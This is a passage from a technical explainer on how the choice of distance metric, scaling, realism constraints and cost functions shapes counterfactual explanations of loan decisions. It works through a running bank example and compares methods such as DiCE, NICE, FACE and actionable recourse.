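Gower distance is the average of these scores, (1/p) Σ δ_k for p features, so it behaves like L1. HEOM, as Wilson and Martinez define it, is √Σ δ_k², so it behaves like L2. It also assigns a score of 1 when a value is missing. If incomes in the bank's data span €100,000 and savings span €40,000, the nearest counterfactual under Gower has €10,000 more income, while the nearest under HEOM has about €6,100 more income and €1,950 more savings.

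A single outlier can stretch a feature's range enough to change the explanation. If one very rich saver joins the data, so that savings span 200, the Gower distance of the savings change drops from 0.0625 to 0.0125. The income change stays at 0.05, so the explanation switches from income to savings, even though neither the applicant nor the model has changed.

The name of a distance also doesn't determine how it behaves. Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2023) point out in *counterfactuals*, a package for the statistical language R, that the explanation method NICE uses HEOM with the scores added as in L1. This is Gower distance without the averaging, so it ranks records in exactly the same order.

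A deeper objection, raised in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019), is that scaling by the distribution of the data is "somewhat arbitrary" from the applicant's point of view, because a competing lender with different data could equate a year of work with a different amount of income. In the loan example, a lender whose customers' savings had a spread of 5 instead of 2 would put the savings change at a distance of 1 and the income change at 1.25. Its letter to the same applicant would therefore cite savings instead of income, even if it used an identical model.

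A feature's MAD measures how much applicants differ from one another, not how easily any one of them could change. Age, for example, varies widely among borrowers, but none of them can alter it. DiCE's *Advanced options to customize Counterfactual Explanations*, a page of the library's documentation, nevertheless presents the default MAD weights as reflecting how difficult a feature is to change. Users can supply their own weights, but a provider that wants them to reflect how hard a feature is to change needs information beyond the spread.

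### Features that rise and fall together

Scaling treats each column separately. Mahalanobis distance also takes account of correlations:

d(x, x′) = √((x − x′)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − x′))

C is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each feature and a measure of how each pair varies together. For two features with correlation r, let u and v be the changes divided by their standard deviations. The formula becomes

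d² = (u² − 2ruv + v²) / (1 − r²)

When r is positive, the middle term reduces the distance if both features rise together. When r is zero, the middle term is zero and the distance is scaled L2. *FOCUS* (2019), a method for explaining models built from many decision trees, describes Mahalanobis distance as equal to Euclidean distance when features are uncorrelated, but that holds only if every feature also has a variance of 1.

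For the loan, take standard deviations of 8 and 2 and a correlation of 0.5. The covariance is then 0.5 × 8 × 2 = 8, and the variances are 64 and 4. For a linear score, the nearest change is proportional to C multiplied by the model's weights:

- income: 64 × 0.05 + 8 × 0.10 = 4.0
- savings: 8 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.10 = 0.8

Raising income by €4,000 and savings by €800 would add 0.28 to the score. To add 0.5, both increases scale up, to about €7,140 for income and €1,430 for savings.

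| Distance | Change in income (€) | Change in savings (€) |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | +10,000, or none | none, or +5,000 |
| Raw L1 | none | +5,000 |
| L1 scaled by 8 and 2 | +10,000 | none |
| Raw L2 | +2,000 | +4,000 |
| L2 scaled by 8 and 2 | +8,000 | +1,000 |
| Gower, ranges 100 and 40 | +10,000 | none |
| HEOM, ranges 100 and 40 | +6,100 | +1,950 |
| Mahalanobis, correlation 0.5 | +7,140 | +1,430 |

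Each row of the table is a true statement about the same refusal. Some rows mention only income, some only savings, and some both, in proportions from 1:2 to 8:1.

Accounting for correlations can also produce odd explanations. If income and savings had a correlation of −0.8 in the bank's data, the nearest case under Mahalanobis distance would have about €13,300 more income and €1,700 less savings. The model rewards savings, so the drop in savings would lower the applicant's score. It appears only because people with high incomes in those data tend to have less savings.

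Still, ignoring correlations can also cause problems. In *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*, Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024) use a linear model to show that Euclidean distance can put counterfactuals in regions where the data have almost no probability. They treat the original and the changed record as a correlated pair from the same population, so the population's covariance affects what counts as near. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling* (2021), which covers the points systems lenders use, describes a more modest option that keeps an ordinary distance and adds a Mahalanobis term to the search. The next section covers methods that measure how densely real cases surround the changed record.

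### Yes/no features and other categories

The MAD is zero for most yes/no features, so it can't be used as a divisor. Suppose 70 of 100 applicants own their homes, which the bank codes as 1, and 30 don't, which it codes as 0. The median is 1, so 70 of the 100 deviations are 0, and the MAD is 0 too. This happens whenever more than half the cases share a value, so it also affects numerical columns such as the number of missed payments, if most applicants have missed none. If a yes/no feature is split exactly evenly, the usual convention puts the median at 0.5, and the MAD is then 0.5 as well. *Principled Diverse Counterfactuals in Multilinear Models* (2022) is therefore slightly wrong to state that a binary feature's MAD is always zero.

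Software needs a separate rule for these columns, and the rule can decide whether a feature ever appears in an explanation. *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets* (2026) replaces a zero MAD with the feature's specified unit or, if there is none, with one millionth. Dividing by one millionth turns a change of 1 into a scaled change of a million. The paper reports very large distances for some features, particularly on Adult, a standard dataset of US census data. A search that minimised such a distance would almost never change those features, even if the model relied on them heavily. DiCE's reference documentation states only that the program substitutes "a practical value".

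*Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (Russell, 2019) divides a change in a yes/no feature by the feature's standard deviation times a constant, which is meant to make the result comparable with the MAD-scaled changes in other columns. For normally distributed data the MAD is about 0.67 standard deviations, so the constant should be 0.67, but the paper prints the reciprocal, 1.48. A characteristic that 6% of people have has a standard deviation of about 0.24, so changing it adds 6.2 to the distance with the correct constant and 2.8 with the printed one. Changing an evenly split feature adds 3.0 with the correct constant. Under this rule, a change in a lopsided feature always adds more than a change in a balanced one. The What-If Tool, a program for exploring models that Dandl and colleagues describe, also gives more weight to changes in lopsided features. For a category change,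 it adds the probability that two cases drawn from the data share a value, which is 0.89 for the 6% characteristic and 0.5 for an even split.

The DiCE paper assigns a distance of 1 to any change of category and 0 to no change. It rejects distances based on category frequencies because, for example, a new educational degree is hard to obtain however many people hold one. Gower and HEOM use the same 0-or-1 rule. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* describes a common approach that adds this categorical distance to the scaled numerical distance, possibly with weights.

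But how much a categorical difference of 1 matters depends on how the numerical features are scaled. Suppose the bank's model has a third feature, a permanent job, that adds 0.5 to the score. The applicant has a temporary job, so changing to a permanent one would be enough to get her the loan. If the bank adds the 0/1 difference to MAD-scaled L1, the job change has a distance of 1 and the income change 1.25, so the letter mentions the job. Under Gower distance, a change of job type counts as much as moving from the lowest income in the data to the highest, and the €10,000 rise is ten times nearer than the job change. If the bank instead uses MAD scaling but averages the two numerical features first, as the DiCE formula does, the income change has a distance of 0.625 and is again nearer than the job change. *CERTIFAI* (2019), another explanation tool, weights the numerical and categorical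 parts by the share of features of each kind, so just adding columns to the form changes their relative weight.

The coding of features with more than two categories also affects the distance. Wilson and Martinez give the example of colours numbered from 1 to 6, where red is 1, green 2 and white 6. Subtracting these numbers would put red five times as far from white as from green, for no reason. Most programs instead use one-hot coding, which gives each category its own column, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the rest. A plain L1 distance then counts every change of category twice, because one column goes from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. The search may also set several columns to 1, or none, and produce a record that no applicant could have. DiCE discourages this with a penalty and finally picks the category with the highest value. Russell's method for linear classifiers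 rules it out with constraints.

Some columns mix numbers and categories. In a home-loan dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO, the column for months since the last missed payment also contains special codes. For example, −7 can mean that there has been no missed payment, and −9 that no credit record exists. If these codes are treated as ordinary numbers, −7 is closer to 0 (a payment missed this month) than to 12 (one missed a year ago). Russell splits such a column into one numerical column and a yes/no column for each code. In one of his results, the model would have rated an applicant "good" if an external risk estimate had been 72 rather than −9. From this, the applicant can learn that the only problem with the application was a missing record.

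Counting every change of category as 1 makes all categories equally far apart. Seldon's software can instead infer distances between a feature's categories, for example from the other features of the cases in each category. The Value Difference Metric, an older measure that Wilson and Martinez discuss, compares outcomes. If 80% of applicants with permanent jobs repaid their loans, 75% of civil servants and 40% of temporary workers, its simplest form puts permanent jobs 0.1 from the civil service and 0.8 from temporary work. This suits the metric's purpose of predicting an unknown outcome from similar cases, but in a counterfactual search it would assign large distances to the changes of category that are most likely to reverse a decision.

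### Five law students

Wachter and colleagues tried three distances on a real dataset. They trained a neural network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons to predict law students' first-year average grades. The inputs were race, grade-point average (GPA) before law school, and score on the LSAT, the entrance exam. Race was coded as 1 for black students and 0 for white students. The network's output was scaled so that 0 meant an average student. For each of five students, they searched for the nearest record that scored 0.

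The table below gives GPA first and LSAT second. Race is 0 in every changed record, so students 3 and 4 also change from black to white.

| Student | Race | Predicted score | Actual record | Raw L2 | "Normalised" L2 | L1 with MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.17 | 3.1, 39.0 | 1.5, 38.4 | 3.0, 34.0 | 3.1, 34.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.54 | 3.7, 48.0 | −1.6, 45.9 | 3.5, 33.1 | 3.7, 32.4 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.77 | 3.3, 28.0 | 5.3, 28.9 | 3.4, 33.4 | 3.3, 33.5 |
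| 4 | 1 | −0.83 | 2.4, 28.5 | 4.8, 29.4 | 2.6, 35.7 | 2.4, 35.8 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.57 | 2.7, 18.3 | 8.4, 20.6 | 2.9, 34.1 | 2.7, 34.9 |

American grade averages normally run from 0 to 4, but under raw L2, the counterfactuals that make the prediction average give student 5 a GPA of 8.4 and student 2 a GPA of −1.6. The search worked correctly, since student 5's absurd record is about 6.1 away under raw L2 and the sensible one in the last column is 16.6 away. GPA has a much smaller range than the LSAT, so a change that is large for GPA adds little to the distance.

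MAD-weighted L1 does not change any student's GPA. It changes only the LSAT score for students 1, 2 and 5, and both the LSAT score and race for students 3 and 4. The "normalised" L2 answers are nearly the same, except that they also change every GPA by 0.1 or 0.2. The loan example showed the same pattern, but here the model's decision boundary need not be straight.

The table omits the first attempt by Wachter and colleagues, which let race vary like any other number even though it was coded as 0 or 1. Raw L2 gave the five students race values of 0.3, 0.9, −0.3, −0.4 and −1.0. MAD-weighted L1 reduced the problem but still produced values such as 0.1 and 0.2. Limiting race to the interval from 0 to 1 would still have allowed fractions, so they ran each search twice, with race fixed at 0 and then at 1, and kept the nearer result. This works for one yes/no feature, but each additional one doubles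 the number of runs. Russell estimates that the FICO data would require about four million.

The formula behind the "normalised" L2 column contains a probable slip. Wachter and colleagues describe dividing each component by its standard deviation, but the printed formula is

d(x, x′) = Σ (x_k − x′_k)² / std_k

The printed formula squares the difference but not the standard deviation, so the units don't cancel. The divisor should be the variance, which is the standard deviation squared. For the loan with standard deviations of 8 and 2, the printed formula gives €5,000 more income and €2,500 more savings, whereas proper scaling gave €8,000 and €1,000. If the bank recorded income in euros instead of thousands, the printed formula would give about €10 more income and €4,995 more savings, while proper scaling would give the same answer as before. It is unclear from the table whether the mistake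 was in the code or only in the printed formula.

Later work has drawn stronger conclusions from this experiment than it supports. *CERTIFAI* cites Wachter and colleagues as showing that MAD-weighted L1 is better than plain L1 or L2 for generating counterfactuals. But their three tables don't include plain L1, so we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from adding up absolute differences and how much comes from scaling. The tables cover only five students and one small network, and nobody asked the students which explanations were more useful. The experiment does establish that raw L2 can give ridiculous answers and that changing the distance fixes them.

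Its treatment of race is less reassuring. Russell, one of the three authors of the original paper, later ran the same five students through a simpler linear classifier, with a method that lists several explanations for each. For students 1 and 2, one of the listed explanations was that they would have fallen below average had they been black. The single nearest explanations from the network had given white students no hint of this. Russell attributes the silence to the scaling: only 6% of the students in the data identified as black, so a change of race carried a heavy penalty. (The MAD of such a column is zero, so the penalty can't have come from the published formula as it stands.)

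### A procedure for choosing

The provider should begin with the purpose of the explanation, because it determines what the scale should measure. Wachter and colleagues defend L1 for checking a record for mistakes by assuming that errors are independent and follow a Laplace distribution, in which small errors are common and large ones are not vanishingly rare. Under those assumptions, the record with the smallest scaled L1 distance requires the most probable set of errors. But each column should then be divided by the typical size of its errors, which may have little to do with how much applicants differ. If the explanation is meant as advice, the scale should reflect how hard each change is to make. If an official will use it to judge how narrow a refusal was, spread among applicants is a reasonable yardstick, provided the official knows that the scale is based on it.

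The next step is to check the units, and the best test is to write the scales as exchange rates. Spreads of 8 and 2 mean that €4,000 of income counts as much as €1,000 of savings. In the bank's model, €2,000 of income adds as much to the score as €1,000 of savings. Scaled L1 therefore picks income whenever the distance's rate is above 2:1 and savings whenever it is below, so the provider can see how far its assumed rate could move before the letter changed. Rerunning the search with a column converted from thousands of euros to single euros will expose a formula like the misprinted L2, because a properly scaled distance gives the same answer in either unit.

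For each column that doesn't hold ordinary numbers, the provider should then check whether the MAD is zero and what the software substitutes if it is, whether one-hot coding counts a change twice, and what happens to special codes and missing values. It should also work out how large a numerical change must be to add as much distance as one change of category. Under Gower distance, a change in income must span the entire range of incomes, which few people would accept if they saw it stated.

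When features are correlated, the provider should check the nearest record before changing the distance formula. If that record combines values that rarely occur together, Mahalanobis distance is one remedy, but the provider should confirm that every change it reports moves the score in the right direction. For example, the letter should not list a fall in savings that makes the applicant's case worse.

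The last step is to rerun the search under a second, equally defensible distance. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), a study of explanations that language models give for their own choices, recalculates its main results under MAD-weighted L1 and under a measure of similarity in meaning. *P²CE* (2026) builds the comparison into the search. It measures each candidate's average change, largest change and number of changes, and discards a candidate only if another is at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one.

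Which options remain still depends on scaling. If the applicant's €10,000 income change and €5,000 savings change are divided by spreads of €8,000 and €2,000, the income option has the smaller average change and the smaller largest change. Both options change the same number of features, so the savings option drops out. But *P²CE* defines the largest change without dividing by any spread, which makes the savings change smaller, and both options stay. When two reasonable distances lead to different features, as they do here, the applicant should receive both explanations.

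## Keeping the nearest point realistic

Minimizing any of the distances in the previous section can produce a record that crosses the decision boundary but resembles no real applicant. This is easy to spot in a table when the record has a grade average of 8.4, but the nearest image that changes the model's decision may look exactly like the original.

A greyscale picture of a handwritten 5 that measures 28 by 28 pixels has 784 pixels, and tiny changes to many of them can make an image classifier answer 3 while people still see the same 5. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example because an attacker could use it to fool the classifier. The same search that Wachter and colleagues run for a loan applicant can produce one, but a viewer learns nothing from it because it looks identical to the original.

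*Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) shows a sketch of a helicopter that a classifier labelled a mushroom. Three automated methods changed a few pixels so slightly that no one would notice, and a fourth found no counterfactual. People who edited the same sketch drew rotor blades.

Freiesleben (2021), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, explains why images are so prone to this. The training pictures cover a tiny part of the space of possible pictures, and those from different classes lie far apart. The closest input with a different label is therefore probably unlike anything in the training data, where the classifier is unreliable. The problem is less common with loan tables because they have fewer features, which depend on one another in simpler ways.

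### What separates an explanation from a trick

Freiesleben proposes two criteria:

- The model must misclassify an adversarial example, meaning that its answer differs from the true label. A counterfactual explanation may be classified correctly or not.
- A counterfactual explanation must use the closest case that changes the decision. An adversarial example only has to lie within some chosen radius of the original.

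A classifier that never made mistakes would have no adversarial examples, but it would still have counterfactual explanations, such as the 9 that looks most like a given 3.

In his loan example, a bank's model has learned from past data that people with more pets repay more often. A refused applicant claims two more pets than she has and gets the loan. If no smaller change would have worked, "With two more pets, you would have been accepted" is a valid counterfactual explanation. The altered record is also an adversarial example if she wouldn't repay, because the model has then made a mistake, which meets the first criterion. If she would repay, the original refusal was the mistake and her lie led to the right decision, so the record isn't adversarial, although she still deceived the bank. Claiming three extra pets would also have got her the loan, but that record would fail the second criterion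 because it wouldn't be the nearest one.

The first criterion works well for digits because a person can recognize a digit by looking at it, but nobody can tell from an invented loan record whether the borrower would repay. Freiesleben accepts that some inputs have no true label and does not count them as adversarial examples. In lending, that may exclude most of the records a search constructs, so the criterion is little help to a bank that wants to know whether its explanation is spurious.

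The second criterion is more useful here. An explanation could take the nearest accepted record and also change the applicant's sex from female to male. If the model ignores sex, it still accepts the record, but Freiesleben points out that the applicant would take sex to be one of the causes. Methods that make explanations more realistic usually return a record farther away than the nearest one, so they risk adding irrelevant changes of this kind.

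### Starting from a real case

The oldest way to guarantee a realistic case is to return a real one, the nearest unlike neighbour. Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2022), in *NICE*, start there and then try to shorten the list of changes:

1. Find the nearest stored case that gets the other decision, counting only cases that the model classifies correctly. For a refused applicant, this is someone whom the model accepts and who did repay.
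2. List the features on which the two records differ.
3. Copy each of the neighbour's values into the applicant's record in turn, and keep the one copy that earns the highest reward.
4. Stop if the decision has changed. Otherwise, repeat step 3 with the remaining features.

The search can't fail, because copying every feature turns the applicant's record into the neighbour's.

The choice of reward affects the explanation. In the earlier example, the bank lends at a score of 2.4, and the applicant has an income of €30,000, savings of €4,000, a temporary job and a score of 1.9. Suppose her nearest unlike neighbour has an income of €38,000, savings of €6,000 and a permanent job. Copying the neighbour's income adds 0.4 to her score, the savings 0.2 and the job 0.5. The sparsity version of NICE rewards the largest gain, so it copies the job and stops. The proximity version rewards the gain per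 unit of distance. With the ranges used earlier, the income change has a distance of 0.08, the savings change 0.05 and the job change 1. This version therefore copies the income, then the savings, and stops without changing the job.

A third version aims at plausibility by using an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a record and then tries to reconstruct it. A large reconstruction error suggests that the record is unlike the training data. The reward is the gain in score multiplied by the fall in this error. Oddly, the formula as printed also rewards a change that lowers the score and raises the error, because the product of two negative numbers is positive.

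NICE thus starts from the nearest real record, rather than the nearest possible one, and copies its values only as far as necessary. Brughmans and colleagues tested ten methods on 40 datasets and ranked them on each case, with 1 as the best. For a neural network, the unedited neighbour had an average rank of 3.1 for plausibility and 5.1 for proximity, while the proximity version of NICE had 4.2 and 1.7. A partly copied record is nearer, but it mixes two people's values and may describe neither a real person nor a likely one.

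### Taking a route through the data

FACE, which Poyiadzi and colleagues published in 2020, also ends at a real case, but it chooses that case by the route to it:

1. Treat every stored case as a point, and link any two points that are close enough together.
2. Give each link a cost, which is its length multiplied by a penalty for sparse data. A common penalty is −log of the estimated density of cases at the link's midpoint.
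3. Find the cheapest route from the applicant to a case that the model accepts with enough confidence and that lies in a dense enough region.

Suppose one accepted customer is 2 units away, across a nearly empty region with a density of 0.05. The penalty there is 3, so the route's weighted length is 6. Another accepted customer is 3 units away, along two links through a region with a density of 0.37. The penalty there is 1, so that route's weighted length is 3. FACE returns the second customer because the weighted length is shorter.

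Nearness here means the length of a route through well-populated regions of the data, whereas the earlier distances measured a direct jump. The intermediate cases are records of different people, and nothing in the graph shows that anyone has ever moved from one to the next, even though they look like steps the applicant could follow.

### Searching a compressed space

The third remedy constructs a new case but limits what the search can construct. A variational autoencoder learns to describe each input by a short list of numbers, z, and to turn such lists back into realistic inputs. The space of these lists is called the latent space. REVISE, one of the methods that Delaney and colleagues tested, searches it by minimising

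ℓ(f(G(z)), y′) + λ‖G(z) − x‖₁

G is the decoder, which turns z back into an input, and ℓ penalises any output other than the desired one, y′. The search starts from the z that encodes the original input, changes it in small steps, and stops when the classifier's prediction for the decoded input changes.

The second term is the familiar L1 distance, so REVISE doesn't change how the distance between two pictures is measured. It only rules out pictures that the decoder can't produce. C-CHVAE, a related method, changes the distance measure as well. Williams and colleagues describe it as sampling points from a sphere around the original's code, so two cases are near each other if their compressed descriptions are.

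Either way, the results depend on the decoder. If it reconstructs an applicant's record badly, the reconstruction will differ from the original before the search has changed anything, and some of those differences may end up in her explanation. In tests by Delaney and colleagues, REVISE turned misclassified digits into well-formed ones, but the classifier's average confidence in the intended label was 0.33, compared with 0.62 for the pixel-by-pixel search. REVISE also failed on many of the rougher sketches.

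### A distance that pulls towards the average

Williams and colleagues leave the search alone and build a new distance from their assumption that the original and changed records are a correlated pair from one population. Let that population be normally distributed with mean μ, and let α, between 0 and 1, set how strongly the pair is correlated. Given the applicant's record x, the expected position of the other record is

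m = αx + (1 − α)μ

This is a point on the line between her and the average customer. The search then minimises the squared Mahalanobis distance from that point, plus a penalty for missing the wanted output.

When α is close to 1, this is nearly the Mahalanobis distance from the applicant, which in the earlier loan example gave about €7,140 more income and €1,430 more savings. Suppose the average customer has an income of €40,000 and savings of €8,000. With α at 0.8, m has an income of €32,000 and savings of €4,800, and the nearest accepted record has about €6,570 more income and €1,710 more savings than the applicant. With α at 0.3, the bank would accept m itself, which scores 2.53, so the explanation becomes €7,000 more income and €2,800 more savings. With that income, however, the applicant would have needed only €1,500 more savings.

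Strictly speaking, this isn't a distance from the applicant. Even at 0.8, the record at m counts as nearer to her than her own record does, which Lewis's official logic rules out. The explanation also depends on the bank's average customer, whom the applicant knows nothing about.

It does help with images. When Williams and colleagues turned a picture of a bag into one that their classifier labelled a T-shirt, their distance produced clear sleeves, while Euclidean distance produced a noisy outline of them. These pictures suggest that a better distance can yield fewer adversarial examples, which Freiesleben had left as an open question, though a few examples don't show how often it does.

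### Uncertainty in place of distance

In *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025) try to replace most measures of a good explanation with measures of the model's uncertainty. They distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the world, as when some applicants with the same record repay and others don't. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, which means that several equally good models can't be told apart even though they disagree.

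The method trains 20 networks to measure both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. If every network gives an applicant a 50% chance of repaying, the uncertainty is all aleatoric. If half give her a 100% chance and half give her 0%, the average is still 50%, but the uncertainty is all epistemic. Low epistemic uncertainty suggests that a changed record is plausible, because the networks tend to agree where data are plentiful.

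Uncertainty turned out to be a poor substitute for nearness. A record just across the boundary should be highly uncertain, but the boundary runs through the whole space, so an uncertain record can be far from the applicant. On FICO's home-loan data, a search that favoured uncertain records returned results at an average MAD-scaled distance of 116. Adding L1 and L2 terms to a search guided by uncertainty reduced its average distance from 5.4 to 2.6.

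Sokol and colleagues therefore outline another substitute, which their experiments don't cover. It measures the likelihood of drawing the changed record x′ from a distribution centred on the applicant's record x. For numerical features they suggest a normal distribution, whose probability falls as Mahalanobis distance rises, so the two rank records identically. The advantage would come with categorical features, where a move from temporary to permanent work could be treated as likelier than a move into the civil service. They also object that ordinary distances are symmetric, although people only get older. The same objection applies to the normal distribution they suggest, which is also symmetric.

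One method finds a counterfactual by drawing several records around the applicant's, keeping the one with the highest predicted chance of the wanted decision, and repeating this from the kept record until a record receives that decision. Each record is likely given the one before it, but the final record may be very unlikely given the applicant's.

### Several cases instead of one

DiCE addresses a different weakness, that a single nearest case may be of no use to the person who receives it. It searches for k cases at once, c₁ to c_k, by minimising

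(1/k) Σ loss(f(cᵢ), y′) + (λ₁/k) Σ d(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

The first two terms play the same roles as in the search for a single case, and the third rewards variety. K is a table with an entry for each pair of cases, equal to 1/(1 + d(cᵢ, cⱼ)), and det(K) is its determinant, a single number that is zero if two cases are identical and approaches 1 as they all move apart. For two cases it is

1 − 1/(1 + d(c₁, c₂))²

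In the loan example, the two candidates are €10,000 more income and €5,000 more savings. Under DiCE's averaged distance, with spreads of €8,000 for income and €2,000 for savings, they are 1.875 apart, which gives a determinant of 0.88. Two similar income changes, of €10,000 and €10,800, are 0.05 apart and give 0.09. With λ₁ at 0.5 and λ₂ at 1, the varied pair has a total of −0.41 and the similar pair 0.23. DiCE, which minimises the total, therefore returns the varied pair, even though the savings change is farther from the applicant than either income change. With λ₂ at zero, the total would include no penalty for returning the same income change twice.

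The distance now also determines which cases count as different from each other. If it gives little weight to savings, two options that differ mainly in savings will look like duplicates. The objective also does not reward plausibility. In the NICE tests with a neural network, DiCE had an average plausibility rank of 6.6 out of 10 and found a valid explanation for 70% of cases. DiCE had no access to the model's gradients in those tests, and a missing explanation received the worst rank.

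### How the methods compare now

These methods are now several years old, but researchers still use them as baselines. Sokol and colleagues compared FACE and DiCE with their own two methods on nine datasets in 2025. They also included Growing Spheres, a method from 2017 that samples points farther and farther out until one crosses the boundary. The averages for the FICO data were:

| Method | Distance from the original | Distance to the nearest real case | Probability of the wanted decision |
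|---|---|---|---|
| FACE | 2.27 | 0 | 60% |
| Uncertainty plus distance | 2.59 | 0.50 | 66% |
| Growing Spheres | 3.35 | 0.77 | 51% |
| DiCE | 3.67 | 0.94 | 75% |
| Uncertainty alone | 5.38 | 3.50 | 98% |

FACE had the smallest distance on six of the nine datasets, and uncertainty plus distance had the smallest on the other three. CLUE, a latent-space method, found counterfactuals on only one dataset.

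FACE came closest even though it can return only real cases. This is strange because DiCE and Growing Spheres can construct any record, including the one FACE returns, so they must have missed nearer records than the ones they found. DiCE gives up some closeness for variety, and Growing Spheres searches under a different distance. Sokol and colleagues also tuned FACE and their own methods but don't mention tuning DiCE or Growing Spheres.

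Williams and colleagues had found the reverse a year earlier on the same home-loan data, using the same software library. They had tuned every method to minimise Euclidean distance, and by that measure FACE's cases were on average about 18 times as far from the original as DiCE's. The two studies also used different classifiers, so we cannot tell how much of the reversal is due to the distance measure. But a provider that picks a method because it "ranked first for proximity" should check which distance the ranking used.

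### The price of a realistic case

The tests by Williams and colleagues also show that more realistic counterfactuals can be farther away. On Give Me Some Credit, another lending dataset, the search by Wachter and colleagues found records at an average distance of 0.006, but only 29% of the five nearest real cases had the wanted outcome. For FACE, the figures were 0.625 and 99%. *Navigating Explanatory Multiverse Through Counterfactual Path Geometry* (Sokol, Small and Xuan, 2025) gives a two-dimensional illustration in which the two explanations with every desirable property are also the most distant.

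A more distant case overstates what the applicant needed. Suppose an applicant earns €30,000 and the bank would have lent at €40,000, but the nearest well-supported case earns €46,000. Telling the applicant "you would have been accepted on €46,000" is true, but it suggests a shortfall of €16,000 instead of €10,000. An official may then mistake a borderline refusal for a clear one. Keeping the case realistic can also add changes that aren't needed to alter the decision. When Williams and colleagues used their own distance measure in the search method of Wachter and colleagues, the number of changes that could be undone without losing the new decision rose from 1.8 to 6.9 on the home-loan data.

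The extra distance can be worthwhile if the applicant intends to act on the explanation. In the NICE tests, the unedited real neighbour of a case classified by a neural network also got the desired decision from a second model 94% of the time, compared with 68% for the sparsest version. An applicant who may face a new model next year has reason to prefer the safer target, but one who wants to know how close she came needs the nearest point where the decision changes. A provider can calculate both and label them.

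Requiring realism affects applicants unequally, because "realistic" here means "common in the bank's records". Suppose 500 of a bank's 10,000 customers are recent migrants with short credit histories, and the other 9,500 have long ones. If both groups are otherwise spread out in the same way, the estimated density around a migrant's record is one nineteenth of the density around a comparable long-standing customer's. In the FACE example, a density of 0.37 gave a penalty of 1. One nineteenth of that density gives a penalty of 3.9, so the penalty for the same rise in income is almost four times as large for a migrant. The path with the lowest total penalty may lead her to a case with a long credit history, even if the model would have accepted her with a higher income and her existing history.

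Past refusals make the gap worse. NICE uses a neighbour who was classified correctly, but a bank can't observe whether someone it turned down would have repaid. If the bank rarely lent to migrants, few of them can serve as the neighbour, and a migrant's explanation will probably be based on someone outside her group. Estimating density separately for each group would remove the penalty for belonging to a small group, but only if the bank has enough records of that group for a reliable estimate.

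## Using the explanation as advice: cost and causation

An applicant who wants the loan next year has to turn her present record into one the bank accepts. The distance functions in the previous sections compare the two records but don't account for the effort of changing one into the other, so the nearest accepted record may be harder to reach than one farther away.

In the running example, the applicant has an income of €30,000 and savings of €4,000, and her score is 0.5 short of the bank's threshold. With differences in income and savings scaled by spreads of €8,000 and €2,000 respectively, the nearest accepted record has €10,000 more income and the same savings. To match that record, she would have to save none of the extra income. If she saves some of each pay rise, the bank will accept her before her income reaches €40,000.

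### Ruling out changes and pricing the rest

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering features she can act on. Their method starts with a set of permitted changes. Age can't be altered, a doctorate can be gained but not lost, and the number of credit cards has to stay a whole number. (Freezing race or sex in this way also keeps it out of the explanation, which can hide discrimination, as a later section explains.) A cost function scores the permitted changes, and the task becomes:

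minimise cost(a; x) over permitted changes a, subject to f(x + a) = "lend"

They solve this as an integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Each feature gets a grid of possible changes, such as €1,000 or €2,000 more in savings, each with a precomputed cost. A 0/1 variable for each change records whether the solution uses it, and the solver may pick at most one change per feature. Together, the chosen changes must close the gap in the score. For a linear classifier, the solver returns either the lowest-cost combination on the grid or a proof that none works. An ordinary counterfactual search can't supply that proof, because it may miss an acceptable change that exists.

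The costs depend on percentiles. Suppose €10,000 more income would move the applicant from the 40th to the 60th percentile of the bank's applicants, and €5,000 more savings would move her from the 50th to the 80th, at an even rate in both cases. Ustun and colleagues propose two cost functions:

- The maximum percentile shift counts only the feature that moves most. The cheapest action is then €6,000 more income and €2,000 more savings, which moves each feature by 12 percentiles and costs 0.12. Raising income alone would cost 0.20.
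- The total log-percentile shift adds up the changes and makes each step harder near the top. Going from the 90th to the 95th percentile costs log(0.10/0.05), or 0.69, while going from the 50th to the 55th costs 0.11. The cheapest action is now to raise income alone, at a cost of 0.41.

They recommend the maximum shift for auditing a model, because a cost of 0.25 means that every successful action moves some feature by at least 25 percentiles. They recommend the log version for producing a flipset, their term for a list of alternative changes to give the applicant. The printed log formula has the wrong sign for upward moves, which gives them a negative cost, so a program that followed it literally would favour the largest increases.

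Ustun and colleagues found that routine modelling choices affected recourse in models trained on data from 30,000 credit card customers. Varying a setting that pushes a model to use fewer features barely changed the error rate, but it raised the median cost of recourse from 0.20 to 0.39 and left some people with no recourse. The cause was a feature recording whether someone had ever defaulted, which nobody can undo. Replacing it with a record of recent defaults would restore recourse.

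Another test compared a model trained on the full range of ages with one trained without anyone under 35. The median cost for young adults was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second, even though both approved 10% of applicants.

Percentiles, like the median absolute deviation, still measure how people differ from one another. The method treats a shift of one percentile as equally difficult for every feature unless an expert supplies other weights. It also assumes that each feature can change without changing the others.

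### Letting effects spread

A structural causal model drops that last assumption. It gives each variable an equation that determines its value from its direct causes and a background factor. For the applicant, in thousands of euros, the equations might be:

- income = u₁
- savings = 0.25 × income + u₂

Here u₂ stands for everything else that affects her savings, such as rent or gifts from family. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing its equation, while the other equations stay as they were. Working out what an intervention would do for this particular applicant takes three steps:

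1. Infer the background factors from her actual record. Her savings are 4 and a quarter of her income is 7.5, so u₂ is −3.5.
2. Replace the equation for income with a trial value, say 36.67.
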